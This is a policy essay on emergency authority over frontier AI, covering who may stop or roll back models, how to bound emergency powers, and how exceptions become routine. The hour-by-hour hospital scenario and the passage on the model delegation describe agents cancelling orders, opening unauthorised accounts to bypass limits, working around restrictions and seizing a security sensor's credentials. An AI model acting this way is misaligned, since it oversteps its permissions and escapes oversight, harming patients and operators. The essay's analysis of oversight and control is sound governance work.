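Amodei has become a leading advocate of giving the government this power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The government could also block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

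He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. The advantage of a compulsory wait over an emergency stop is that it applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to declare that something is wrong. The difficult decision is then whether to shorten the wait. A developer might ask for this if, for example, the new model could help repair a serious flaw in its safeguards. Somebody outside the company should have to agree, because this permission would have consequences that are hard to reverse.

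Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards.

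Sacks has a point about assessments and audits, which cost a small company money even if nothing goes wrong. His argument is much weaker against an emergency power to stop a dangerous system, because most companies would never receive an order. A law could spare small developers the audits and still let officials stop a small model that was attacking hospitals. Anthropic may well gain from the rules Amodei proposes, and it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before he published them. That financial interest is a reason to let somebody else write the details, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

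Agencies can act too quickly as well as too slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Yet the Commerce Department consulted so little that it issued an order against Anthropic only about a day after Andy Jassy's warning.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that proposals for AI kill switches are dangerously unclear about who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which half of US adults wanted AI development to pause. Public concern gives elected officials a stronger claim to the power to stop AI systems, but also pressures them to use it too readily. An agency is most useful when a company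 refuses to stop a system or cannot reach it. It should normally need a technical body's finding before giving an order.

### Courts

Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Strict product liability rules start in the European Union on 9 December. Liability leaves the company free to decide but makes it pay if its product does harm. This addresses a weakness of leaving the decision to developers, since a company that must compensate strangers has more reason to worry about harming them.

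Legal liability can't stop harm already under way, and a company can't pay for damage much larger than everything it owns. A judge can order a stop, but usually knows only what the two sides have presented. Courts are better suited to deciding whether an emergency measure should continue over a company's objections, because by then there is time for argument and the judge gains nothing from either decision.

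### Who can reach the system?

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* starts from the premise that no single organisation has authority or control everywhere an AI emergency might spread. It proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and an organisation could lose a financial bond if it failed to act as promised.

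For example, a developer might plan to withdraw a faulty model within ten minutes, while a hospital's plan allows four hours to call in staff. It is much better to discover this mismatch on paper than during an emergency. Companies have reasons to resist, because a precise plan limits their freedom and exposes the trade-offs they are willing to make. A less ambitious registry, covering only services that lives depend on, would be easier to start.

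### One emergency, hour by hour

Suppose a software company sells an agent that orders medicines for 60 hospitals. The agent uses a developer's model, and a new version came out on Tuesday. In the early hours of Thursday, the agent begins cancelling orders that it takes for duplicates. It also opens extra accounts at wholesalers to get round their order limits. The five powers could be divided like this:

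| Time | What happens | Power | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 1 a.m. | A hospital pharmacist finds that the agent has cancelled an insulin order | Raise the alarm | The pharmacist |
| 1:20 a.m. | The software company confirms the fault and turns off cancellations | Declare and stop | Its duty engineer, alone |
| 2:30 a.m. | The developer finds unauthorised accounts at four other customers and blocks its agents from opening more | Declare and stop | Its incident commander, alone |
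| 4 a.m. | The developer offers an untested patch | Permit | The developer's engineer and the software company's chief pharmacist, together |
| 9 a.m. | A firm running its own copy of the model doesn't answer its phone | Declare, then stop | A safety institute declares; a government agency orders the cloud company to disconnect the firm |
| Friday | The firm wants its servers back | Extend | A judge |
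| The following month | Everyone wants to know what went wrong | Review | People who took no part |

The advocates would probably agree about the first twenty minutes. The duty engineer could turn off the whole agent, but most of the hospitals have nobody on the night shift who can order by hand. Turning off cancellations does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

They would start to disagree at half past two, when the developer could go further and withdraw the new version from every customer. Wang would probably let the software company refuse, since it answers to the hospitals for missing medicines. Someone who favours developers would reply that the software company can't know what the model is doing at other customers. The developer should withdraw the new version from customers who can do without it, and give the hospitals a few hours to call in staff. If the agents started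 breaking into the wholesalers' systems, the developer's veto should prevail.

Two people must approve the patch at four o'clock because each knows something the other doesn't. The developer's engineer knows which tests the patch has skipped, and the chief pharmacist knows what a wrong order could do to a patient. Either can refuse, in which case the hospitals order by hand once staff arrive. An embedded evaluator should watch the decision and report on it without a vote, though an advocate of outside oversight might want the evaluator's approval too. Patients are waiting, and a third approval would make a good patch more likely to be blocked. If each person would independently approve a good patch 90% of the time, it would get through 81% of the time with two approvals and 73% with three.

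The disconnection at nine would cause the biggest argument. The developer can't stop a copy that runs on somebody else's servers, so without a public authority perhaps nobody would stop it in time. Sacks would presumably prefer to let the firm's victims sue. Wilkinson and colleagues might let the institute do more than declare the danger. Keeping the declaration separate from the order adds perhaps half an hour, but it prevents officials from disconnecting a company merely because they dislike it, and the institute from expanding its own powers by finding more emergencies. The order should name only that firm's servers.

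By Friday the firm can explain itself to a judge, who decides whether the disconnection should continue. The developer will probably say that the software company gave its agent too much freedom, and the software company will probably blame Tuesday's update. Neither should choose the reviewer, nor should the institute, because the reviewer will be examining its declaration.

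## How can emergency authority be limited in scope and time?

Even the right person can use an emergency power too widely or keep it too long. Governments have faced this problem for more than two thousand years, and constitutional theorists have proposed several solutions. The theorists were mostly thinking about wars, revolts and terrorism, so a company can borrow only some of their ideas.

### A dictator for six months

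*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the Roman Republic's rules for dictators, who were temporary officials with extraordinary powers. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who governed for a year at a time, appoint a dictator. Neither consul could appoint himself, so both had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months and could not be reappointed.

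The Roman dictator usually had a stated task, such as fighting a particular enemy or holding an election when the consuls could not. He had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. About ninety dictators held office over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none stayed beyond the six-month limit.

These limits worked among aristocrats who expected to take turns in office. After the dictatorship had gone unused for more than a century, the general Sulla revived it in 82 BC without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later. Both men had armies that the Senate could not stop.

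Ackerman thinks the Roman system would be impractical today because modern countries choose experienced leaders, and it would be odd to replace a leader like Winston Churchill just when the war was going badly. But a company can use the Roman rule that whoever declares an emergency doesn't get the extra power, without replacing its chief executive in each emergency.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) classifies emergency powers partly by who declares the emergency and who then acts. In Rome, different people filled these two roles. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president does both, after consulting people who cannot veto the decision. Charles de Gaulle invoked the article in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months. Stable democracies now more often have parliament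 pass an ordinary law that temporarily gives the government extra powers.

The weakness of this classification is that two formally separate bodies can still answer to the same person. A parliament controlled by the president's party may approve whatever the president wants. A company's safety committee may likewise approve whatever the chief executive wants if the chief executive decides its members' pay.

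### Making each renewal harder

Ackerman's own proposal is for emergencies that follow a terrorist attack. The government could act alone at first, but it would then need more and more support from legislators to continue:

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

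After about seven months, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. In the US, by contrast, majorities in both houses of Congress aren't enough to end a national emergency over a president's objection (Weitzman, 2021).

Ackerman expects few politicians to oppose emergency powers right after an attack. A few months later, a politician who has already voted for them twice can more safely say that the situation is under control. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully but also to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

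In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object that Ackerman leaves the emergency powers themselves vague. They also think a temporary regime is "short when it needs to be long", because much of the useful work against terrorism, such as translating and comparing intelligence, goes on every day. And they warn that once the emergency label exists, politicians will find it hard to tell the families of a dozen murdered shoppers that the attack was not an emergency.

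Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's view of politicians rules out his remedy. If they are as ready to exploit a panic as he believes, it is hard to see why they would pass a law that restrains them, or obey it during the next panic.

A company could copy Ackerman's rising majorities with a committee of five, requiring three votes for the first renewal, four for the second and all five for the third. If each member independently recognised a continuing danger 80% of the time, the first renewal would pass 94% of the time, the second 74% and the third only 33%. Ackerman can accept such a rule because he expects the need for emergency powers to fade if no further attack comes, but a flaw in an AI model stays just as dangerous until somebody repairs it.

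Rising majorities therefore seem a poor way to limit stops, but they suit permissive overrides quite well. A company may have a good excuse for running an untested correction on the first night. By the second week it has had time to test the correction, so it should need more people's approval to keep running it untested.

### Breaking the rules openly

Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), asks why democracies repeatedly overreact to crises and then regret it. Traditional approaches to emergencies include applying the ordinary law unchanged and adjusting it to accommodate the emergency. Adjusting the law risks leaving the new power in place for the next government. Tribe and Gudridge recall that Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point in 1944, when the US Supreme Court upheld the expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes. He thought the ruling would do more lasting harm than the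 military order, because later governments could rely on the ruling.

Gross would instead have officials break the law if they believe they must, admit it publicly, and wait for the public to approve or punish them. The uncertainty is deliberate, because an official who might go to prison will want to be very sure that the danger is real. Whoever altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 broke the rules without telling anybody, so they did not meet Gross's requirement of public admission.

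The usual objection is that forgiveness also sets a precedent, because if the public forgives one president for breaking the law, the next can cite the case. The New Republic's *Executive Decision* makes this point about a similar proposal by another scholar, Benjamin Kleinerman.

Judging decisions afterwards can also reward luck. An engineer who skips a test without incident will probably be praised, while another who takes the same risk and breaks the service may lose their job. Many employees would respond by doing nothing, which wouldn't help a customer with a burning heater. For emergencies that a company can foresee, writing the authority down in advance is fairer. Gross' approach still makes sense for emergencies it can't foresee. An engineer who has to go beyond the written authority should say so at once, and the company should judge the decision on what the engineer knew at the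 time.

### Do legal limits hold in a crisis?

All this assumes that people obey the limits. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticise the view that courts should enforce constitutional rules as strictly in an emergency as at other times. Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, argues that politics constrains an American president but law barely does. On this view, a president gives up emergency powers because voters are tired of them, and a legal expiry date matters very little.

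*The Bound Executive* (2021), a survey of more than a hundred countries, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often restrained national leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that leaders can't be restrained in an emergency. But a pandemic lasts for months, which gives judges time to hear cases, so the survey is weaker evidence about the first night of a cyberattack.

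*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. The other 87% don't prove that the law restrained governments, since some may not have wanted to do anything it prohibited. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, democracies were more likely than autocracies to break the rules, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026).

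Requiring a second chamber of parliament to approve an emergency was associated with more unlawful declarations. Perhaps governments in a hurry skip the extra step. That would be a reason to require few approvals and make them quick, rather than to require none.

The evidence for strict triggers is better. Unlawful emergencies were more common under constitutions that allow emergencies on more grounds, and the pandemic study also links permissive provisions to unlawful behaviour. *Emergencies* (2022) found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt, who wrote it, suspect that governments use natural disasters as a pretext for taking more power.

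*Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The estimate depends on the analysis, and an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put it at 59%. As the earlier title suggests, an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy in trouble as well as a cause. *Constitutions of Exception* (Katz and McCubbins, 2018) argues that emergency clauses themselves threaten democratic stability.

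Without emergency clauses, people would still be tempted to bypass normal rules. According to a comparison by the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has used formal emergency powers, but also a series of presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Similarly, if a company makes emergencies hard to declare, its staff may call an untested release "maintenance".

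Within a company, Posner and Vermeule's doubt applies more to a chief executive than to a duty engineer. Software can withdraw the engineer's emergency access at midnight, whether or not the engineer respects the rule. A chief executive can order someone to restore access, so limits at that level depend on the board, regulators and customers. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues that political controls on governments can sometimes work faster than legal ones. A company's closest equivalent to pressure from a parliament is probably a large customer threatening to leave, and customers may react before the board or regulators do.

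### A model delegation

An AI developer could put the useful parts of this into a document that fits on one page:

If waiting for normal approval risks serious harm, the duty commander may restrict a model or roll it back. With a second engineer's agreement, the commander may also withdraw it from everyone or release an untested correction. The commander must choose the least disruptive measure likely to be enough, and must activate a customer's continuity plan before withdrawing a model from a listed critical service. Nobody may use this authority to release a new model, disable monitoring without a replacement, delete records or amend these rules. Measures lapse after 24 hours, though the safety committee, without the commander, may renew them for three days at a time, up to 14 days in total. Every measure needs a written condition for restoring service, and two people may end it early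 once the system meets that condition. Within an hour, the commander must record the evidence, the measure and the alternatives. The company must promptly tell affected customers what changed and when it will decide next.

Clause 1 mainly prevents hesitation. The words "serious harm" prevent a product team from declaring an emergency to meet a launch date. The second engineer protects against one person's bad guess in the two cases where a mistake would affect the most people.

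Clause 2 prevents a local fault from becoming a worldwide outage. The June 2026 order, which cut off every user of two models, would have been hard to justify under it. The clause's last four words also matter, because an agent that adapts to restrictions may try to work around a mild one. The commander could apply the clause by naming one milder measure and explaining in a sentence why it wouldn't work.

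Clause 3 prohibits acts that would let somebody hide an abuse or make the power permanent, and acts that are too important to decide overnight. The list is deliberately short because a forbidden act may be the right one in a real emergency. For example, a complete ban on disabling monitoring would have been too strict. If an agent gets hold of a security sensor's credentials, as happened at OpenAI, staff may need to disconnect the sensor and use another.

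The expiry in clause 4 prevents a measure from continuing just because everyone has forgotten it or assumes someone else is in charge of it. Letting a committee decide on extensions also prevents the commander from defending a mistake by prolonging it. The committee needs deputies who can be reached quickly, or a necessary measure could end because two members were unavailable. For untested corrections, the company could also require a larger majority for each successive extension, as Ackerman proposes.

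Staff also have to decide what happens when a measure lapses. If the heater retailer's corrected text expired on Sunday night and the old text came back, the agent would again tell people to plug in the recalled heater. When a correction lapses, the affected function should be turned off and the questions it handled should go to a human.

The record in clause 5 prevents people from later changing their account to make their decisions look better. A guess made during an emergency can seem obvious or stupid afterwards, depending on how the emergency ended. The one-hour limit resembles the nuclear industry's reporting rule, though an AI company could accept a few rough lines. The commander should not be able to edit the record after writing it.

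Customers who don't get the notice in clause 6 may waste hours looking for a fault in their own systems, or switch to a workaround more dangerous than the original problem. Notifying customers also makes it harder to keep an embarrassing override secret. The company can omit details from the notice that would help an attacker.

Clause 7 prevents a stop from hurting the people who depend on the model, and it removes an excuse for never stopping. If a developer has no plan for its hospital customers, someone can always argue that stopping the model now is too dangerous. The developer and the hospital have to write the plan beforehand and test it, perhaps by having staff order medicines by hand for one morning.

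Clause 8 prevents a hasty restart, like OpenAI's in early July, and keeps the people who ordered the stop from changing their demands. A good condition for restarting might be that a filter blocks the reported attack in at least 99 of 100 attempts and that an outside tester can't get the attack working again within two days. "Once the model is safe" wouldn't work as a condition, because the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met.

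### When the danger outlasts the deadline

Suppose on a Friday night a researcher shows the developer a prompt that gets its model to give working instructions for making a nerve agent. The commander blocks nearly all chemistry questions. A poisons helpline and several drug laboratories lose a tool they use every day, but few people would call the block unreasonable.

The engineers find they must retrain the model, which will take three weeks. The committee renews the block until clause 4 ends it on the fourteenth day, when the repair is still a week away. By then the prompt has spread online, so the model is more dangerous without the block than it was on the first night.

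The best defence of the two-week deadline is that it usually gives the company's normal decision-makers enough time to adopt the block as an ordinary rule. But suppose the block costs $2 million a day and the two executives who must agree on keeping it can't. Nobody has been hurt so far, which one takes as proof that the danger was exaggerated and the other as proof that the block works. The deadline passes while they argue, and the model starts answering chemistry questions again. If someone copies the instructions that week, the company can't undo that later.

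Without a deadline, the block could stay for years because nobody wanted to sign off on lifting it, and the laboratories would have no date on which anyone had to listen to them.

A ninth clause could make a narrow exception for a measure if ending it might cause mass deaths. The measure would stay in force past the fourteenth day until the board voted, and the board would have to meet within two days. An outside expert would first have to confirm the danger. Without this check, staff who had always wanted the model to avoid chemistry could describe almost any question about pesticides as a step towards a weapon.

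This exception would still sometimes keep a harmless model restricted for too long, and a board could abuse it by repeatedly postponing its vote. It is probably worth having anyway, because the company can compensate the laboratories for a lost month but can't take back the instructions. Ackerman similarly proposes that governments compensate innocent people they detain.

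## How do exceptions become routine, and what prevents it?

A company can limit each override carefully and still end up granting one every week. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the US space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called the process the normalization of deviance. People depart from a rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they no longer think of it as a departure.

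### The O-rings on Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas wasn't supposed to reach the rings, but from 1981 engineers found heat damage to the rings in some recovered boosters. They reported the damage, studied it and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

At each review, NASA compared the new damage with what it had accepted last time, instead of with the original design, so a slightly worse burn looked like a small change. The standard was cautious in 1977 and very risky by 1986, but nobody had ever decided to move it that far. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

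Formal waivers contributed to this. In 1985, after a ring burned through, NASA imposed a launch constraint, so no shuttle could fly until somebody had dealt with the problem. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought these waivers had compromised safety, and found that no system required all levels of management to consider them.

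The waivers followed NASA's procedures. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejected the usual account, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. A waiver should make people stop and think, but at NASA it also gave each flight a document showing that someone had already done so.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three places discussed a forecast of 22°F (−5.5°C) by telephone the night before the launch. Engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. After years of accepted damage, the engineers had to prove the danger, when the managers should have had to prove the launch was safe.

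### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospital computer systems usually limit which patients' records each employee can open. Patients arrive unexpectedly and staff cover for one another, so many systems let an employee override the limit by entering a reason, which the system logs.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined override logs in Norway and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons were standard phrases or uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse. If hospital staff opened 5,000 records a day this way and each check took three minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours a day.

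A random sample would be more practical. If 10% of the entries were improper, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If only 1% were improper, it would include one about 39% of the time, so a sample that size would usually catch a widespread habit but could easily miss one employee snooping in records. The stated reason for an entry also has to be more specific than "patient care" for the auditor to judge it.

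Most of the staff were probably doing their jobs. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons to work out what ordinary access should have covered. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* describes one change to ordinary access, basing it on a decision to treat the particular patient rather than on the employee's role. A nurse who is treating that patient then doesn't need to declare an exception.

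### Dismissed alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses that a patient's kidneys may not handle. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the alert overrides appropriate. The alerts themselves are often poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed.

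Other overrides were mistakes. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 of these warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. Of the 289 overrides the researchers checked, only 85 were appropriate.

One of the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts in Poly and colleagues' review was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. This can be good evidence against an allergy warning, as when a patient took penicillin last year without a reaction. It is much weaker evidence against a warning about kidney damage, which can build up slowly.

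Alert fatigue among clinicians seems to depend more on the volume and repetition of alerts than on the passage of time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped 30% with each additional reminder per visit, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be harder to treat, which could explain part of the drop.

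### National emergencies that don't end

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to prevent exceptions from becoming permanent. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee had found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one about banks from 1933. The Act ended them. It also requires the president to publish each new declaration and specify which legal powers it activates, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress voted to end one in 2019, but Donald Trump vetoed the measure.

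Presidents had declared 89 emergencies under the Act by September 2025, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 still active. From 1981 to early 2025, presidents declared about seven per four-year term, The Spokesman-Review reported, and Trump has since declared them at a much faster rate.

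The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists each one. Of the 33 that presidents declared up to 14 September 2001, this is what had happened by June 2026:

| Outcome | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president ended it by order | 22 |
| Presidents were still renewing it | 9 |
| It expired because nobody renewed it | 1 |
| Nobody ever formally ended or renewed it | 1 |

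The oldest of the nine dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The one that expired, in 2013, concerned Russian uranium, and a new emergency declared in 2012 already protected the same property. The orders that ended at least four of the 22 also declared new emergencies. So automatic expiry did almost nothing here, because the person who wanted the power could keep it by publishing a notice.

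A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Seven of the nine emergencies involve a law that lets presidents impose sanctions and other economic controls once they have declared an emergency, and a dispute with Iran can outlast several presidents. But in such cases the declaration is just a formality for using an ordinary foreign policy power. Congress could create a separate sanctions power with its own limits and reserve emergency declarations for actual emergencies.

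### Fast routes in software

CrowdStrike, a security company, updated the software on its customers' computers in two ways. It released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay a version or two behind. It sent out data for recognising new attacks by a faster route without those stages, because attackers change their methods quickly.

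On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file by the fast route and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024).

The file required the program to read 21 inputs when the program had only 20. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company trusted the file because of a stress test in March, an automatic checker that turned out to have a bug, and the success of earlier files of the same type. But CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that those earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input. The program never had to look for that input, so the earlier files' success didn't show that a file requiring it would work.

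Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 also began with a data file, one that helps recognise automated visitors to websites. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. After a change to database permissions, the file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

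The December outage began when engineers switched off a testing tool during urgent security work. The change itself could have waited, because by Cloudflare's own account the tool had no effect on customer traffic. It went out instantly because Cloudflare sent all changes of that kind the same way.

| Event | What kind of departure was it? |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's data file, July 2024 | Permanent fast route, in regular use |
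| Cloudflare's data file, November 2025 | Permanent fast route, running automatically |
| Cloudflare's switched-off tool, December 2025 | Permanent fast route, used during urgent work |
| Cloudflare's temporary bypass of failed software, November 2025 | Real emergency exception, which reduced the damage |
| Customers' own workarounds during that outage | Real emergency exceptions |

All three outages came through permanent routes, where nobody had to declare anything. The companies haven't explained how those routes began, so we can't assume that each was once an emergency measure. The customers' workarounds could still become permanent. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether they had a plan to undo services set up "just for now".

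### Why a clean record is so persuasive

Suppose skipping a test saves a company $20,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, so on average each skipped test loses the company $30,000. But a manager who skips 30 tests in a year has a 74% chance of causing no damage at all. In that case, the manager can show $600,000 in savings and no accidents, while a colleague who spent $600,000 running the same number of tests has no visible benefit to report.

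Skipping the test also benefits the team immediately, while the damage may come months later and fall on somebody else. This adds moral hazard to the problem.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every launch had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an accident, the risk per trial could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 30 skipped tests without harm, the risk from each skip could therefore still be about 10%, and it would take about 300 to make a risk above 1% look unlikely.

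Even that assumes the trials are alike. None of the earlier shuttle launches had been nearly as cold as Challenger's last, and none of CrowdStrike's earlier files had used the 21st input. AI models change faster than rockets. When the UK AI Security Institute applied its judgement about open internet access for earlier models to more capable ones, it was relying on the record of different systems.

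The standard can also weaken through small concessions. Suppose the heater retailer shortens its 48-hour trial by a tenth for an urgent release, and each later release cuts another tenth from the previous trial's length. After ten releases the trial lasts under 17 hours, although no single cut exceeds five hours.

### Do the remedies work?

Automatic expiry has the longest record, but it has worked poorly, at least when the person holding the power can renew it alone. The American experience is a good reason to give renewal to someone else and require more than a signature. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, discusses the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that would make an emergency lapse unless Congress approved it. Groups on both the left and the right have called for reform, but Congress hasn't passed the bill, so there is no evidence yet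 on how often legislators would refuse approval.

A public register let outsiders count national emergencies, but it didn't hold down their number either. A short register with specific reasons is better than a complete log that nobody reads. The Norwegian logs recorded far more but were much less useful, because they mixed trivial entries with serious ones and often left out the real reason.

None of these cases tested a cap on the number of exceptions. A strict cap seems like a bad idea because it could block a request like the heater recall. It would be safer to require a more senior person's approval for any exception after the fifth in a quarter.

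Review by outsiders is promising but unproven. The argument for it comes from Challenger, where someone who hadn't accepted the previous year's damage would have been more likely to compare the O-rings with the original design. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that knowledge at NASA was scattered among groups that tended to be secretive, so an outsider would need access to all of them. CrowdStrike hired two independent firms to review its code after the outage, but that doesn't show the reviews prevented anything.

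Drills solve a different problem, which is that people can't use emergency powers they have never practised with. During its outages, only a handful of people at Cloudflare had emergency access, and only to a few tools. By spring 2026 it had built backup ways into 18 important services, and on 7 April more than 200 staff rehearsed using them. This should make repairs faster, but it doesn't limit exceptions, and the Norwegian hospitals show the risk of giving emergency access to more people. Cloudflare should count how often staff use these routes when nothing is broken.

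The best-supported remedy is to revise a rule when people keep making exceptions to it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians became more willing to accept alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* reports that a project led by nursing informatics staff also reduced interruptions by finding alerts to retire or redesign.

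This evidence is still thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that related ideas, such as ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason for overriding the serious ones, have worked only in single-site studies. Better acceptance of alerts also doesn't necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also revised their rules, but made them stricter. CrowdStrike now releases its data files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Cloudflare sends out most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic checks that can reverse them. It admitted when planning this that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". It also uses AI to check new code against its engineering rules, and code that seems to break one needs an extra human review. These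 changes address the faults that caused the outages, but the companies are judging their own work.

The serious objection to revising a rule is that revision can make the drift official. NASA kept reviewing its standard for the O-rings, and each review accepted a little more damage. A company should therefore use new evidence to test whether a proposed revision serves the original rule's purpose, and should not count exceptions that went well as proof. It may end up with a stricter rule, or a separate fast route with its own quick tests.

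### A quarterly register for an AI developer

To notice drift, a developer has to count more than the number of exceptions. An invented developer's register for one quarter might look like this:

| Rule set aside | Times the rule applied | Exceptions | Still open | Skipped checks done later | Problems those checks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour trial of new instructions | 80 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
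| Safety tests before a model update | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No internet access for agents under test | 40 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Live monitoring of agent tests | 200 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The 28 skipped trials are probably the least worrying of the first three rows, even though they stand out. If 24 of them corrected factual mistakes, as the heater retailer's new text did, the company needs a faster procedure for factual corrections, perhaps a two-hour trial and a second reader. It could design the shorter trial to catch problems like the one that turned up in one of the 28.

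One of the three updates that skipped safety testing later failed. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the failure is reason enough to stop granting these exceptions until someone understands why it happened.

The internet access row is the worst. Five of its six exceptions are still open, and it shows no problems only because nobody looked for any. A manager who read just the last column would think this rule was as safe to relax as the monitoring rule, where staff later examined both unmonitored tests.

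The developer also needs a trigger for revising rules. Once exceptions exceed 10% of the times a rule applied, or three people have requested exceptions for the same reason, the developer could require the rule's owner to change the rule or start refusing such requests within 30 days. The first three rules in the table exceed the 10% threshold, at 35%, 25% and 15%, but the monitoring rule, at 1%, does not. The threshold is a guess, and a company should probably set it much lower for rules that guard against catastrophes.

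Counting refused requests and unrecorded exceptions as well would make the register harder to manipulate. If an approver refused none of the quarter's requests, the approval may be a formality. Someone outside the product teams should look for unrecorded exceptions by comparing the register with the company's technical records, because staff can improve every other number by leaving exceptions out.

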